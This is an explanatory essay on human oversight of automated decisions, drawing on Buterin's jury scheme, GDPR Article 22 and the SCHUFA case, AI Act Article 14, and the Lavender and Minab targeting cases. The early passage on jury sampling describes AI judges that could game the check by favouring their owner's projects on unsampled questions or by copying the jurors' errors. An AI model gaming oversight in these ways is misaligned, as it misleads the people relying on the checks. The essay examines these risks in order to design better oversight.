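People can also judge a few cases themselves and use the results to choose an automated judge for the rest. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, recommends this in his February 2025 essay "AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel." In his proposal, many AI systems answer every question, a human jury carefully answers a small random sample, and the systems that agree most closely with the jury get the most influence over the final result.

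One of his examples is a scheme for dividing money among the open-source projects that Ethereum depends on. There are far too many projects for a jury to compare, so anyone can submit a model that assigns credit to all of them, and jurors decide only a few comparisons, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. This lets people set the standard without giving any single AI system a monopoly on applying it.

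The models must commit to their answers before they know which questions the jury will get. Otherwise, a model could answer the jury's questions carefully and favor its owner's projects in the rest.

The rarer the errors, the larger the sample people need to check. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, they need to check a number of cases equal to about three divided by the error rate. If they recognize only half of the errors they come across, they need twice as many cases.

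| Judge's error rate | Cases to check if people recognize every error | If they recognize half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 59 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,990 |

Finding one error takes far fewer cases than measuring how common errors are. People need to check about 460 cases to estimate a 5% error rate to within two percentage points. They need nearly 700 cases per judge to have an 80% chance of telling a judge that agrees with them 90% of the time from one that agrees 85% of the time, though they need fewer if both judges answer the same questions. A jury of ten volunteers can check that many cases once, but probably not every week.

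The jury's mistakes also distort the ranking. Suppose jurors answer yes-or-no questions and are right 80% of the time. A perfect judge would agree with them 80% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated to theirs, would agree 74% of the time. A judge that had learned to copy all their mistakes would agree 100% of the time and rank first, although it would be right only 80% of the time. Giving jurors more time, or a critic to point out what they missed, would therefore improve the choice of judge as well as the individual verdicts.

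The chance of catching a flaw also depends on which cases people sample. In the factory example, one design in 1,000 lacks the safety valve, so a random sample of 299 designs has about a 26% chance of including one. But when the judge picks the best of 1,000 designs, 63% of its picks lack the valve. An engineer who inspects three winning designs, from three separate searches, has a 95% chance of finding at least one without the valve.

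## When do law and military practice count a choice as human?

A loan officer who can in principle reject a computer's advice, but turns down every applicant with a low credit score, may only be signing off on the computer's decision. European law gives people extra rights when software decides alone, so it has to distinguish a human decision from a formal approval. Armed forces face the same problem when software suggests what or whom to attack.

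### The credit score that counted as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on a person or affect them about as seriously. One of the GDPR's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. Article 22 bans such decisions unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorizes them or the person explicitly consents. Even with a contract or consent, the person can ask for a human to step in and can contest the result.

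European regulators still treat a decision as "solely" automated, and therefore subject to the ban, if an employee merely clicks "confirm." The employee needs the authority and competence to change the result, and should consider all the relevant data.

A harder case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman whom the court papers call OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. When she asked, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its methods but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

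The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) disagreed. In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), it ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refuse the loan when the score is too low. The CJEU also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA could reply that it had decided nothing and the bank generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had reached the number.

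Under the judgment, an agency whose credit scores have this much influence can still produce them, but it needs one of the exceptions in Article 22. The judgment doesn't set a threshold for relying "strongly" on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal blog, points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave.

A high rate of agreement can mislead, though. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications with low scores and refuses 980. Its loan officers may have copied the score, or they may have read every file and found that those applicants couldn't afford the loan. The bank could find out by hiding the score on 100 of the 1,000 files, chosen at random. If the officers still refuse about 98, the score influences few decisions, but if they refuse only 60, it influences many.

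The European Commission has since proposed weakening Article 22. *The Digital Omnibus*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped the proposal.

### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act regulates the design of the system as well as the decision. Its rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems for hiring, education, credit and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider has to supply such a system in a form that lets the people overseeing it do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

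- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Unusually for a law, Article 14 names a psychological bias, automation bias, but it only requires that overseers be able to stay aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice misled even the AI-trained doctors in the Pakistani trial.

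Most of Article 14 is compatible with a system that acts first while a person watches. It requires people to approve an action in advance only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out a wanted person's face on a street camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

A second reviewer can help screen out false matches. Suppose 100,000 people pass a camera and 10 of them are wanted. The system flags all 10, along with 0.1% of the others, or about 100 innocent people. A reviewer who confirms 20% of the false matches and 90% of the true ones would leave about 20 innocent people and 9 wanted ones. If a second, equally good reviewer checked those matches and made independent mistakes, about 4 innocent people and 8 wanted ones would remain.

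But two colleagues looking at the same blurred image won't make independent mistakes. Recital 73 of the Act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, allows both reviewers to come from one organization and one of them to be the system's operator. EU or national law can also waive the two-person check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

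Companies don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment postponed them a few days before that date, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

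Inspectors will then have to judge whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but finding out whether the people who do the job would press it in time takes an experiment with them.

### Can oversight rules excuse bad systems?

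Ben Green thinks such rules can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and objected that people mostly can't do the job these policies give them, which fits the evidence on how carefully people review AI proposals. He also objected that the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable. An agency can adopt a bad system, point to the official who signs off on each case, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

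Human review can catch errors and still leave people worse off if it leads an institution to adopt a less accurate system. Suppose a welfare office wrongly rejects 5% of claims. It adopts software that would wrongly reject 10%, but only because officials will review every rejection. If the officials correct a fifth of the errors, the office will wrongly reject 8% of claims, up from 5%.

Green would make agencies justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

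One reply is that people do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), list other purposes, such as treating people with dignity, slowing a process down and giving someone responsibility for the result. This is a good defense of appeals, where a claimant can tell an official something missing from the software's data, but a weaker defense of an official who clicks through files without meeting anyone. Making that official responsible for an error is unfair if they had no realistic chance of noticing it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone," after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

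Another reply is that institutions should improve bad oversight rather than abandon it. Sterz and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an effective overseer needs the power to change what happens, access to the relevant facts, self-control and suitable intentions. Green could accept all of this and still ask for a test before the system goes into use. He and his critics mainly disagree about what to do when nobody has run one. His answer seems safer for decisions that are hard to undo, such as evictions.

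### Twenty seconds for a target

The AI Act doesn't cover systems built or used only for military purposes, so armed forces depend on the laws of war and their own procedures.

In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on an Israeli system called Lavender. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the Gaza war. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval." The sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorizing a bombing, mostly to check that the person was male, although the army knew that the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

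The Israeli army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law and the army's own rules.

A person approves the attack in both accounts, but the accounts differ on whether that person examined the evidence. Neither is enough to establish what officers usually did, since one relies on six anonymous officers who described 20-second checks and the other on a written rule that officers may not have followed. At 20 seconds per name, one person could check 37,000 names in about five working weeks, while at an hour per name the same list would take a team of 18 about a year.

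### The strike on a school in Minab

The software company Palantir makes the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. Senior US officials said the Pentagon relied on it to identify top-priority targets in Iran and to help choose weapons (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The US and Israel began that war on February 28, 2026, and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, Newsweek).

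That same day, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in the southern city of Minab. O'Connor puts the dead at 156 civilians, including 120 children, and other counts differ somewhat. US officials have told several news organizations that the strike was American, but in July Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had not directly accepted blame. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the public account comes largely from unnamed officials.

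IBTimes UK's *Overreliance on Palantir AI System Contributed to US Strike* (2026) reports that officials involved in the investigation blamed outdated intelligence, rushed targeting and excessive reliance on Maven. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) also lists old satellite images. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

Two other reports describe different failures. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, says that in 2019 an analyst flagged changes at the site, which the US had listed as an Iranian naval facility. The note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's systems weren't connected. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the targeting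 platform itself contained repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency."

Both reports could be true, since a general warning about old data is different from a note about one building, but the failures they describe need different remedies. If nobody saw the note, the people choosing lacked information, and more time with the same file might not have helped. If officials saw the warnings and went ahead, they had enough information to stop and check.

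The AI's part in the strike is also unclear. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Anthropic's Claude reportedly ran inside Maven at the time. The Decoder reported that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

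David Petraeus, a retired US general, also believes that a human made the final decision in Minab. Even if he is right, that person may have approved a file more than six years out of date.

The strike also does not show that targeting with AI causes more mistakes than targeting without it. O'Connor recalls that in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, without AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. A fair comparison would need the rate of mistaken strikes under each method. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterward.

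US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Software could easily flag a file that nobody has updated in years. But if CNN's sources are right, officials already had such warnings, so the software would also need to block the strike until someone rechecked the site.

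### What 1,000 targets a day leaves for each decision

If one team reviewed 1,000 targets in 24 hours, it would have 86 seconds for each. With more teams, each would have proportionally more time per target. O'Connor also reports 13,000 targets by the end of the first month, which is about 433 a day.

| Review teams working around the clock | Time per target at 1,000 a day | Time per target at 433 a day |
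|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 2.8 hours |

The table can't show how long anyone actually spent. The number of teams isn't public, and planners may have studied many of the targets for months before the war. The totals also count only the targets the military struck, so if reviewers rejected half of what they saw, they had twice as many decisions to make and half as much time for each.

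The time spent on a review also doesn't measure its quality. A reviewer may need only a minute to confirm that a warship is still at its pier, but without a recent picture, even an hour may not be enough to discover that a school is listed as a naval facility. Still, Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review targets and that mistakes will follow.

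### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats use the phrase "meaningful human control" for the kind of oversight that a quick signature doesn't provide. The British group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate about autonomous weapons in 2013, and governments still disagree about what it means. US policy instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force," which doesn't necessarily mean that a person must approve each attack.

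Under Sharkey's stricter guideline for weapons, letting a person pick from a list of targets may be acceptable, but only if that person has the time and attention to judge whether each target is legitimate. Sharkey rejects having a person approve a single target chosen by the software, because this invites automation bias. But a list may not prevent that bias, since the radiologists given a ranked list of wrong diagnoses followed it.

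In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for such control. First, the system's behavior should respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Second, its results should be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. If the reports about Minab are accurate, the strike failed the first condition regardless of who approved it, because it went ahead even though the building had become a school, which should have stopped it. Outsiders can't judge whether the strike met the second condition without the Pentagon's findings.

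On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The governments did not decide whether the text will be legally binding. The US had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

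The new rules may not cover systems like Maven. Autonomous weapons are usually defined as weapons that, once switched on, select and attack targets without further human action. This definition excludes software that recommends a target to an officer, even if the officer approves in seconds. Article 22 has the same weakness, since a person's involvement can take a decision outside the rule. The CJEU addressed this by asking how much the lender relied on the score. Negotiators in Geneva could likewise ask how much an officer relies on the software's recommendation.

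### How to tell whether someone really chose

The legal and military sources describe the same few conditions in different words. The person choosing needs time, information and the authority to refuse. Outsiders also need a record of refusals to check whether anyone uses that authority.

| Condition | What an inspector could ask for |
|---|---|
| Time | Minutes spent on each decision, especially on the busiest days |
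| Information | What the reviewer's screen showed, and how old the data was |
| Authority to refuse | What happened to the people who refused, and how often a superior overruled them |
| Record of refusals | How many there were, the reasons, and how many proved right |

A person can have formal authority that takes too much work to use. A loan officer who has to write a two-page justification for each score they override will probably override fewer of them. The inspector could compare how much work it takes to say yes and to say no.

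The law is weakest on recording how often people refuse. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs that identify the people who verified a match, but it doesn't require anyone to calculate how often they reject one. That rate would mean little by itself, for the same reason that Claude Code's 97% approval rate does. An army could learn more by adding targets with known faults to its exercises, such as a clinic still labeled as a military site, and counting how many its officers refuse when working at wartime speed.
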